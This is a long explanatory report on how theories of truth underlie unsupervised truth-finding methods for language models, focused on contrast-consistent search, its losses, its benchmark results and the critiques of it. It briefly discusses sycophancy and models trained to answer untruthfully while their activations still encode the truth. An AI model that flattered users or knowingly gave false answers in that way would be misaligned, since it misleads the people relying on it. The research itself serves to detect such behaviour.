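# Theories of truth behind unsupervised truth-finding methods for language models

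## What the methods look for, and four theories of truth

Unsupervised truth-finding means getting true answers, or labels of "true" and "false", out of a language model without using correct answers supplied from outside. A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues; today's chatbots are language models with further training. Usually, people teach such a system to tell true from false by marking a few thousand statements as true or false and training it to give the same marks. Some unsupervised methods instead search for answers that are consistent with one another. Others take the answer a model gives most often, reward an answer for helping to predict other answers, or have two models argue and keep whichever answer survives.

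All of these methods need a stand-in for truth that a computer can calculate without looking anything up. The stand-ins are much like older philosophical theories of truth, and the standard objections to those theories give a fair first guess at where the methods will go wrong.

### Working without an answer key

Labels from people are fine for questions that people can answer, but people share mistakes, and a model trained on their labels learns those mistakes too. People also can't check some things, or can't check them with reasonable effort, such as a very long proof or a claim in a field where only a handful of specialists could judge it. Raters still have to mark answers they can't check, so they go by how the answers look. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) describes how a model trained on ratings can track very accurately what raters approve of, including confident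 presentation and deference, while its claims about the world get less accurate. Reynolds treats sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, as a clear example of a model learning the wrong target well.

Several terms from machine learning recur in this report. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses *pretrained model* for a model trained only on text. Such a model just assigns probabilities to the next token, which is roughly the next word. Developers usually then train it as an assistant, often by having people rate its answers, but some truth-finding methods work on the pretrained model directly. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, with a long list of them for every token at every stage of the processing. A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations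 to detect some property of the text, such as whether it is in French or whether it is true. A *label* marks a statement as "true" or "false", or an answer as "better" or "worse" where the items are answers to compare. A *labelling* assigns a label to every item in a set.

The question "Are bats blind?" can illustrate all the methods. Bats can see, but the belief that they are blind is common, and English has the saying "blind as a bat". Models usually vary their answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and in this example, which uses invented figures, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. The correct answer is in the minority, but the model still gives it because its texts include zoology as well as the saying. A method that finds truth should return "no".

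### Four theories and what is wrong with each

Under the correspondence theory, which is the one most people would give if asked, a statement is true if it matches how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), an entry in an online reference work that philosophers write and revise, sets out a textbook version. The world contains facts, which consist of things and their properties, and a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. The belief that Samuel Ramey sings is true because the world contains a fact made of Ramey and singing, and it would be false if there were no such fact. Similarly, "Bats are blind" is false because bats can see, whatever anyone believes. A slim majority of professional philosophers also favour this theory. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence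 Theory of Truth*, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence. Only 6.9% chose an "epistemic" theory, which ties truth to what people can know or justify.

The classic objection to the correspondence theory is that it makes knowledge impossible, because no one can step outside their own mind to check whether a thought matches reality. The usual reply is that we can recognise something without checking what it consists of. Water is H2O, but people recognised water for thousands of years without knowing that, and even a chemist can identify it by taste. Likewise, we can find out that a statement is true without directly checking its correspondence with reality. Defenders add that rival theories are no better off, since checking one belief against all of one's others is also hard.

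That reply is a good one for people, who can see and taste things. Someone unsure about bats can go and watch some. A method that works only on a text model's outputs can't make such observations, so the objection, which is a metaphor when applied to minds, describes the method's set-up fairly literally.

The coherence theory, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, holds that a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with a certain set of propositions. Coherence theorists disagree about what coherence requires and which propositions belong in the set. Mere consistency is too weak a requirement, because two statements that contradict each other can each be consistent with the set, and both would then have to be true. Better candidates are entailment by members of the set or mutual explanatory support. The set might contain what actual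 people now believe, what people would believe at some limit of inquiry, or what an all-knowing being would believe.

In 1907, Bertrand Russell raised the classic objection that many incompatible sets of statements are coherent. It is known as the "Bishop Stubbs objection", after an example of Russell's, according to The Philosophers' Magazine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Jane Austen instead. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with a set of statements about a victim and a trial, while "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with a different set, so coherence alone gives no ground for preferring the second statement. Choosing the largest or simplest set doesn't help, because two incompatible sets can be equally large and equally simple.

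Coherence theorists reply that they mean coherence with a set of propositions that people believe, not with any set one could make up, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. The philosopher Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe the set they do. If the answer is a fact about people, the theory seems to rely on correspondence after all. If the answer is coherence with more beliefs, there is a regress. James Young, who defends the theory, replies that it can be a fact that people believe the set while truth still consists in cohering with it. The dispute is unsettled. *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth* also argues that philosophers dismiss the theory so glibly that the textbook distinction between coherence and correspondence needs redrawing.

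Even if the coherentist's answer succeeded, it would rule out little for language models. It would exclude the claim that Austen was hanged, because no one believes it, but not the claim that bats are blind. Many people believe that, and so does the model, to the extent that saying so in 60% of its answers amounts to a belief.

On a consensus theory, a statement is true if the relevant parties agree on it, or would agree under stated conditions. Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, gave the best-known version in the 1970s, in which truth is what people would agree on in a discussion open to everyone, free of pressure, and decided only by the better argument. This version appeals to hypothetical agreement because whole populations have agreed on falsehoods. The American philosopher Richard Rorty came close to equating truth with actual agreement when he described it as "what our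 peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) reports that critics object that this makes truth relative to one's audience and confuses being true with being justified.

Idealising the agreement avoids that problem but creates another, which Hilary Putnam came to see in his own related theory. It is unclear how anyone could tell what the ideal conditions are, or whether a given discussion has met them. Judging this from outside requires the god's-eye view that the theory was meant to do without, and judging it from within one's present beliefs is circular. A computer can't run the discussion Habermas had in mind but it can count votes, so it measures actual agreement, which faces the more serious objection.

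Pragmatist theories come in two main versions. In 1878, the American logician and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He later mostly stopped referring to fate and tied truth to what investigation would settle on if it continued forever. William James gave a looser account in 1907, calling truth "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", by which he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole.

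The objection to James is that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless, so truth can't be usefulness. Russell added that it is often harder to find out whether a belief is useful than whether it is true. Peirce's version is easier to defend, but it has trouble with what he called buried secrets, questions that have an answer although no amount of inquiry could now find it. How many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807 is presumably one. Nobody can apply Peirce's definition in practice, either, because nobody is ever at the end of inquiry.

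When Peirce wrote about inquiry, he meant science, with its instruments and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his view leaves room for a kind of correspondence, because such inquiry is constrained by an independent world. People who investigate bats for long enough will at some point look at a bat. Argument between two language models adopts Peirce's idea of inquiring for long enough, but without the observation.

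Deflationists reject the question that all four theories try to answer, which is what makes true statements true in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), they hold that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, that the same goes for every other statement, and that there is nothing more to say about truth. On this view, true statements have no shared explanation. Political history explains why "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true, while physics explains why "the earth revolves around the sun" is true. The word "true" is useful because it allows generalisations such as "everything Smith says is true", which would otherwise take an endless list. Deflationism gives little help to anyone who builds a truth-finding method. It implies that "bats are blind" should be labelled true if and only if bats are blind, but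 the method still needs a way to make a score computed from the model match whether they are.

### How a method can assume a theory

A truth-finding method computes a score for each possible answer or labelling and uses a procedure to find one that scores well. Software holds no views about truth, so saying that a method "assumes" the coherence theory is shorthand for saying that if truth were the kind of coherence that the score measures, a perfect score would guarantee true labels. On any other theory, a perfect score doesn't guarantee true labels, and we need a further argument that high-scoring labels will also be true.

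Three questions help identify which theory a score matches: what the score rewards, which labellings score perfectly, and whether the score would change if the fact changed while the model and its texts stayed the same.

Take the simplest consistency score imaginable. It gives one point whenever a statement and its negation get opposite labels. What it rewards is plain enough. For the second question one can just count. The pair "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind" has four possible labellings, two of which get the point, and one of those two is correct. With $n$ unrelated questions there are $2n$ statements and therefore $2^{2n}$ labellings. Of these $2^n$ score perfectly, and still only one is correct. For ten questions that makes

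$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ labellings}, \qquad 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ of them perfect}, \qquad 1 \text{ correct}.$$

The score therefore rules out more than 99.9% of the labellings but leaves a thousand competing ones. This is a numerical example of Russell's objection. A richer score that also checks how different questions bear on one another would leave fewer, but coherence doesn't guarantee that only one labelling will remain, or that it will be the correct one.

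To illustrate the third question, the changed-fact question, suppose that tonight a disease blinds every bat in the world. By morning, "Bats are blind" is true. The model's developers fixed its parameters months ago, and the texts it learned from have not changed. It still answers "yes" 60% of the time, and its activations on the sentence are identical, so any score computed from its answers or activations is the same too. A method that wrongly picked "yes" before the disease will therefore still pick "yes" afterwards, and will now be right.

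Reynolds makes the same point more generally, arguing that a change in the facts after training has ended can't affect what a text-only model produces. Sampling many answers and keeping the one they converge on doesn't change this, because it only strengthens what Reynolds calls internal convergence. An outside check requires a source of information about the facts that doesn't depend on that convergence, such as a search engine, a camera, or running a program to see whether it works. A system with these tools may well pass the changed-fact question for the matters they cover, but it passes because of the outside help.

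It is fair to object that the changed-fact question holds the texts fixed while changing the fact, since in real life the texts would change too. If bats had always been blind, zoologists would have noticed and written it down, and the model would have learned it. Reynolds calls this *derivative answerability*. People corrected their claims against the facts, the corrections shaped the texts, and training passed some of the effect on to the model. So a "no" to the changed-fact question shows that when a method's labels are right, the texts carried the information and the score only picked it out. It doesn't show that the labels are false, or even unreliable.

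Texts vary greatly in how much information they carry about the world. Reynolds points out that dense propaganda can leave traces in a model as persistent as those left by a literature of measurements, even though its writers were correcting for party discipline and audience response. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024), Arai and Tsugawa reverse the changed-fact question by keeping the fact and changing the texts. They argue that if every "Apples are red" in the training data were replaced with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would likely come to believe that apples are rainbow-colored. They did not run this experiment, but it is hard to see how it could turn out otherwise for a model that learns about apples only by reading. Popular misconceptions are a mild natural version of the same thing. In the bat example, the training data contains both the saying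 and the zoology, and a score has to distinguish between them without any observations of bats.

### A test for truth or a definition of it

An obvious objection to reading theories of truth into methods is that someone can use coherence to decide what is true without thinking that truth *is* coherence. Detectives rely on whether stories fit together, but they don't suppose that the fit makes someone guilty. Philosophers have long distinguished an account of truth, which says what being true consists in, from a test, or criterion, which is a sign for judging whether a statement is probably true. A designer can take correspondence as the account and coherence or agreement as the test, and most designers would probably recognise this position as their own.

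The American idealist Brand Blanshard, a coherence theorist, argued against that position in 1939, though his argument is not a strong one. He held that coherence is the test of truth. If truth consisted in correspondence, he argued, coherence could not be the test, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match reality. He concluded that truth doesn't consist in correspondence. Nicholas Rescher pointed out in 1973 that the argument works only if coherence has to be an infallible test. If coherence is a good but fallible test, we should expect a coherent set of beliefs to fail to match reality now and then.

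The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates how coherence could be a good sign of truth with an old comparison to witnesses in court, whose testimonies can lead to a verdict when they agree even though none would be enough alone. Mathematical results show when such agreement makes truth likely, which depends heavily on whether the witnesses are independent. The same entry raises the isolation objection, which asks how coherence among beliefs can, by itself, show anything about the world outside them. Agreement among witnesses can be evidence about the world because they were present at the events they describe.

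So the objection is right about people, and about Blanshard, but it is less convincing about a model in training. Rescher's position requires a test, the truth that it tests for, and some way of noticing when the two differ. A doctor who treats a high temperature as a sign of infection can also send a blood sample to the laboratory, and over many patients the profession learns how often the sign misleads. Unsupervised training has no such independent check. It adjusts the model, or the probe, towards whatever scores well, and where a false labelling scores as well as the true one, nothing in the process favours the true one. The designer may have intended the probe's output to mean "true", but the training used only the score, and without labels nothing else fixes what the output means.

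Hofweber and colleagues argue for something close to this in asking whether pretrained models have beliefs. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective, whatever its other benefits. A pretrained model's internal states have a different standard, which is whether they help to predict the training text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text best, a model with that picture inside it would not be defective as a model of text. They allow that later training can change the standard, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers. But this requires raters who can recognise truthfulness, and an unsupervised method has to do without them. Their argument concerns belief, so applying it to truth-finding scores is a further step, though it looks like a small one.

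The reply is weakest for questions whose answers researchers already know. They can hide those answers from the method and count how often it gets them right, and good results are evidence that the score tracks truth on questions of that kind. The reply is strongest for questions that nobody can check, which are the ones the method is needed for. To trust the score on those, researchers have to extrapolate from the questions they could check.

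Pairing these methods with theories of truth is an interpretation. Most of the people who devised the methods state no theory of truth, and the methods don't require them to have one. Some writers on language models do endorse one, however. Arai and Tsugawa, for example, argue that a consensus theory suits conversational models best, because human ratings affect a model as approval and sanction affect a speaker, and so settle which of its sentences count as correct. They seem ready to accept that if everyone who rated a model's answers believed that bats are blind, "yes" would be the model's correct answer to "Are bats blind?"

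## Contrast-consistent search: a probe trained to give opposite answers to opposite statements

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a truth probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to get around the mistakes that models learn from human texts and ratings. Those mistakes appear in a model's outputs, so they worked from its activations instead. They hoped that a model would represent internally whether a statement is true, even while outputting something else, and that they could find this representation using only the logical relation between "yes" and "no".

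### Training the probe

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions without answers. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", to make a *contrast pair* such as "Are bats blind? Yes" and "Are bats blind? No". The researcher knows that one of the two is true and the other false, but not which is which. Any two answers that exclude each other will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the tone of a film review.

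The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations for each, usually at the last token. These activations, $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" text and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" text, differ for two obvious reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. A probe that picked up the different words would be worthless, since it would just sort the texts by their last word. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations. They average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts:

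$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Before this step, the "Yes" texts and "No" texts form two separate clusters, and afterwards both are centred on zero. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this removes the most salient difference within the pairs, and that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most salient difference is knowledge.

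The probe itself is very simple. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma$:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The weights $\theta$ define a direction in the space of activations. The further a text's activations lie along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the text being true. Training changes only $\theta$ and $b$, not the language model.

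If there were labels, training would push these probabilities towards them. CCS instead minimises the sum of two penalties, or *losses*, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is zero when at least one of them is 0. Suppose that the probe gives "Are bats blind? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are bats blind? No" a probability of 0.1. The consistency loss is $(0.9 - (1 - 0.1))^2 = 0$ and the confidence loss is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Other pairs of probabilities work out as follows:

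| "Yes" text | "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither loss is enough on its own, because a probe can minimise either one without distinguishing between any texts. Giving every text 0.5 makes the consistency loss zero, and giving every text 0 makes the confidence loss zero. The sum of the two losses penalises both of these probes, but a probe can still get it down to 0.2 by giving every text 0.4.

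Burns and colleagues get an answer by averaging two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. If $p(x^+) = 0.9$ and $p(x^-) = 0.3$, the average is $(0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8$. An average above 0.5 counts as "Yes", provided that a high number means "true".

### Which side is true?

The first two rows of the table have exactly the same losses, although they give opposite answers about whether bats are blind. Similarly, if the probe's probabilities are consistent, reversing its direction turns every 0.9 into 0.1 and every 0.1 into 0.9 without changing its overall loss. So even a perfectly trained probe only sorts the texts into two groups, with the two halves of each pair in different groups, and the losses don't determine which group is the true one.

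Burns and colleagues chose which direction of the probe to count as "true" by scoring the predictions both ways on each test set and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the correct labels, but only for a single either-or choice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) likewise reports the better of the two directions for CCS, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also uses labels to choose the direction.

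The choice makes the results look better, since no probe can score below 50%. Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this effect using probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets. Burns correctly replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts the errors to a fifth, but 75% is a much more informative baseline than 50%.

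The paper also proposes a way to choose the direction without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Bats are blind" and "Lisbon is in Portugal" in different groups. If the groups are the true and the false statements, exactly one of these two is true, so "Bats are blind and Lisbon is in Portugal" must be false, and the same sentence with "or" must be true. The researcher runs the probe on the "and" sentence, and the group it lands in is the false one.

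This works because swapping "true" and "false" throughout makes "and" behave like "or", but still leaves a statement and its negation with opposite labels. The researcher can therefore use their knowledge of what "and" means to work out which label means "true".

Burns and colleagues described this fix but did not test it. The fix needs a model whose activations reflect whether a compound sentence is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think such models exist. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on labeled simple statements also beat chance on statements joined by "and" and, by a smaller margin, on statements joined by "or".

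Even if the fix works, it only determines which of the probe's two groups of statements to call "true". Suppose the probe has found what most people believe instead of what is true. Most people believe that bats are blind, don't believe that Lisbon is in Spain, and would reject the two claims joined by "and". The fix would correctly label the disbelieved group "false", so the probe would classify "Bats are blind" as true.

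### Results on six models

The tests covered six models and ten datasets. Some of the datasets contain questions about whether a review is positive, what a news story is about, or which ending suits a story. BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions, is the closest to the bat example. Burns and colleagues took 1,000 items from each dataset (500 from the smallest), with each of the two labels correct half the time, and phrased them in about nine ways. They trained on 60% of the items and tested on the rest.

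*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* compared CCS with zero-shot answering and with a probe trained on the same activations using correct labels. *Zero-shot* answering takes whichever answer the model rates as more probable, and its calibrated version shifts the threshold so that half of the predictions fall on each side. The supervised probe served as a rough upper bound on CCS's accuracy. The averages exclude one model, T0, because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

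| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| **Average of these five** | **67.2%** | **71.2%** | **83.7%** |
| T0 (left out) | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

CCS beat the model's own zero-shot answers by 4 points on average, which closes about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. Without T5, the average gain would be just under 2 points. CCS's accuracy also varied about half as much between phrasings as zero-shot accuracy did.

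A CCS probe trained only to tell good Amazon product reviews from bad ones averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. If the probe had merely found some quirk of the reviews, it should have failed on news topics and story endings. In another test, Burns and colleagues set up DeBERTa so that its outputs carried little information about the answer. CCS got 93.7% on the Amazon reviews, while their best method using the outputs got 71.6%.

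There are two reasons for caution. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that every training set was balanced between the two labels, which may have helped CCS. The method also did worse on newer benchmarks in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, even with the best layer and the better direction. It reached 67% on school mathematics problems and 53% on judging which of two chatbot replies is better, where 50% is the lowest possible score. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, is the benchmark most like the bat example, and CCS reached 63% on it.

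### When the model is misled

Burns and colleagues most wanted to show that CCS can find the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. To test this, they put a series of absurd questions and answers before each item, including claims that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work by eye beams. A model that continues text in the same style should keep giving wrong answers, even if its activations still distinguish true from false.

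With this prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. So at least in this model, the probe picked up information that the outputs no longer reflected.

It is less clear that the model was imitating falsehoods, though. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that the prefix had much the same effect when its answers were correct, so accuracy may have dropped simply because the prefix was odd. The prefix mostly did little harm to the other models' accuracy and even improved GPT-J's, which leaves UnifiedQA as the only real test. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA they probed. CCS's accuracy held up on activations from the encoder, which processes the input, but on those from the decoder, which produces the output, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as the accuracy of the model's outputs did.

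Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later provided better evidence for the same idea. They trained models to give untruthful answers in certain contexts, then fitted probes, some with labels and some without, on truthful contexts only. Probes on the middle layers still worked well in the untruthful contexts, so training a model to output something false evidently doesn't have to erase the information about the truth in its activations.

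### The coherence in the losses

CCS matches the coherence theory fairly directly, because its score depends only on how labels fit together. Burns and colleagues derive the consistency loss from the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They suggest reading the confidence loss as the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

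That second reading is a bit generous. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed can accept that it landed either heads or tails and still give each a probability of 0.5. This is logically consistent, but the confidence loss penalises it because the loss favours a definite opinion on every question.

The losses also require much less coherence than philosophers usually mean by the word. They are computed separately for each pair, so they don't test whether the answer about bats fits with an answer about how owls or moths see. As with the simplest consistency score, $2^n$ labellings of $n$ unrelated questions are therefore still perfect. Requiring one direction in the activations to produce all the labels narrows these down. In effect, how the model organises statements determines the labelling, and the losses only set which kinds of labelling are acceptable.

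Several results suggest that this organisation matters more than the logic. Burns and colleagues tried dropping the two losses and simply using the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. This got 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. The similarity is less of a coincidence than it looks. If $X$ and $Y$ are the positions of the two texts along some direction, then, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) recount in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*,

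$$\text{Var}(X - Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The first two terms are large when texts lie far from the middle, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when the two halves of a pair move in opposite directions, which resembles consistency. Searching for the biggest difference within pairs therefore already favors roughly the same things as the confidence and consistency losses.

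Schouten and Bloem also trained probes on Llama-2-7B with each loss alone and with both together, using a slightly different confidence loss. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 99% with both losses, 98% with the confidence loss alone and 70% with the consistency loss alone. On film reviews, it was 87%, 81% and 60%. The consistency loss alone did poorly even when they used another method to stop the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Their explanation is that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which are often the ones that matter in a contrast pair.

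Roger similarly found that on questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, which is the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false, and still picked the right answer most of the time. This weakens the case for a coherence interpretation of the method, because the labels were accurate without being especially coherent.

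This reasoning depends heavily on a further claim by Burns and colleagues, that truth has consistency properties which "few other features" in a language model are likely to share. If many features share them, low loss is weak evidence that a probe has found truth. Other researchers later proved that arbitrary features can also satisfy the losses. Schouten and Bloem give a natural example from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. The direction that contrasted most strongly within COPA's pairs tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second-strongest direction seemed to track truth, and was right 70% of the time.

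The method also needs models to handle negation properly, and not all of them do. *Represented but misread (2026)* reports that in the pretrained versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements about cities and countries labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Its output apparently depended on whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". Once the models had been trained further on example answers, the same kind of probe labelled negated statements correctly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs (2026)* reports the same reversal in early layers but not in middle ones, and Bao and colleagues found that more capable models handle negation more consistently. A direction that is unaffected by "not" gives a statement and its negation similar probabilities, so CCS would reject it even if it worked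 perfectly on simple statements. Burns and colleagues mostly used pairs of answers instead of sentences with "not", which may have avoided some of this problem.

### Burns's case for a small number of truth-like features

Shortly after the paper came out, Collin Burns explained in more detail why the approach might work, including for models with more knowledge than people have. His argument starts from the premise that models learn to represent whatever helps them predict text. Representing whether a passage is true should help, since true statements tend to appear with other true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models (2025)* later showed this happening in a tiny model trained on sequences of two facts, which were either both correct or both random. The model developed a direction that separated true from false, and it predicted the second fact more confidently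 when the first was correct.

Burns adds that networks often represent useful features as simple directions, which a linear probe can find, and that truth obeys logical rules that most features don't. Sentiment and grammar, for example, need not flip whenever "Yes" becomes "No". A few other features might flip as truth does, and Burns calls these *truth-like*. The most obvious one that a probe might find instead of truth is whether a human would say the statement is true.

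The argument's strength is that CCS doesn't have to find the right feature on the first try. A researcher could find one truth-like feature, then search for another that also has low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and repeat this until none are left. If the list is short, choosing from it takes very little information. Three yes-no decisions are enough for eight candidates, and ten for 1,024. Burns expected to need between one and three decisions, and thought most of the problem would be solved even if it took ten.

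Researchers might also be able to make the last few decisions without labels. On a question that no human can answer, the feature for what a human would say should be near 50%, while the feature for what a very capable model itself takes to be true should be near 0% or 100%. Many people are confidently wrong about bats, but the bat example is not an objection, because the researcher needs the hard questions only to identify the right feature and can then use it on every other question.

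The argument is good if the list is short. But a language model has to predict text by all sorts of writers, including cranks who are certain about things nobody knows, and a feature for what a crank would say would also give confident answers to the hard questions. Researchers have to look to find out how many such features there are.

Roger trained one CCS probe after another, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had dropped only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered average accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that picking the right one would take at least 20 yes-no decisions. Burns answered that the 20 probes might all reflect a single feature. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries between them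 would sort the statements in nearly the same way.

Burns is probably right about those datasets, because two probes that are each right 91% of the time can disagree on at most 18% of the questions. But people know the answers to these questions, so "true" and "what a human would say" mostly coincide, and probes that agree on them could still disagree where popular belief is wrong. By Burns's own account, the paper doesn't show that CCS can tell a model's beliefs from human opinion, and Burns guessed at the time that existing models represented only something like what a human would say is true. If so, a method built on coherence was finding a kind of consensus, and its answer about bats would depend on whether that consensus was closer to the zoologists' view or to the saying.

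## Consistent labels that are not about truth: random words and a character's opinion

Burns and colleagues' case for CCS depends on the assumption that few other features are as consistent as truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that this assumption is false in theory by proving that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS losses perfectly. They also planted irrelevant features in the text, such as the word "Banana", and found that probes often learned those instead of the answers.

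### Two theorems about the losses

Let $h$ be any rule that gives each question $q_i$ a 1 or a 0. The rule can be about anything, such as the length of the question. According to the first theorem, the probe

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$$

has a loss of zero, and its answers are exactly those of $h$. The proof just substitutes this probe into the two losses:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

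The confidence loss is zero because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so either it or $1 - h(q_i)$ must be 0.

For example, let $h$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't:

| Question | $h$ | "Yes" text | "No" text | Loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are bats blind? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Lisbon in Portugal? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
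| Do spiders have eight legs? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

This animal detector gets one question right out of three, and no probe can have a lower loss. (A real probe can only get very close to zero, since $\sigma$ never quite outputs 0 or 1.)

The second theorem covers the imperfect probes that training actually produces. Take any probe $p$ and any set of answers $g$ that one would like it to give. Wherever the probe already agrees with $g$, leave its two probabilities alone. Wherever it disagrees, replace each probability with one minus itself. The new probe $p'$ gives the answers in $g$ and has the same loss as the old one. In symbols, with $f_p(q_i)$ for the original probe's answer,

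$$p'(x_i^{\pm}) = p(x_i^{\pm}) \oplus \left[f_p(q_i) \oplus g(q_i)\right], \qquad a \oplus b = (1-a)\,b + (1-b)\,a$$

The bracket equals 1 where the two answers differ and 0 where they match.

Suppose that a probe gives 0.9 and 0.3 to the two halves of a pair. Reversing the probe by subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.7, and the consistency loss is 0.04 both times. The original confidence loss drops from 0.09 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and removed it by squaring the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. The smallest value is 0.1 before and after the reversal, so the corrected loss is 0.01 both times. The second theorem holds for this corrected loss, which they also used in their experiments.

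Both theorems concern which probes exist, but don't establish which one training will find. A linear probe can't learn a rule that has no matching direction in the activations, and most arbitrary rules may have none. Which of the remaining rules the probe learns depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the training procedure. It could still learn truth every time, but the losses don't guarantee it.

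### Planting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random seeds, which set its starting weights, and reported all 50 results. They also applied two standard methods to the differences within contrast pairs: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of largest variation and which Burns and colleagues had also tried, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters.

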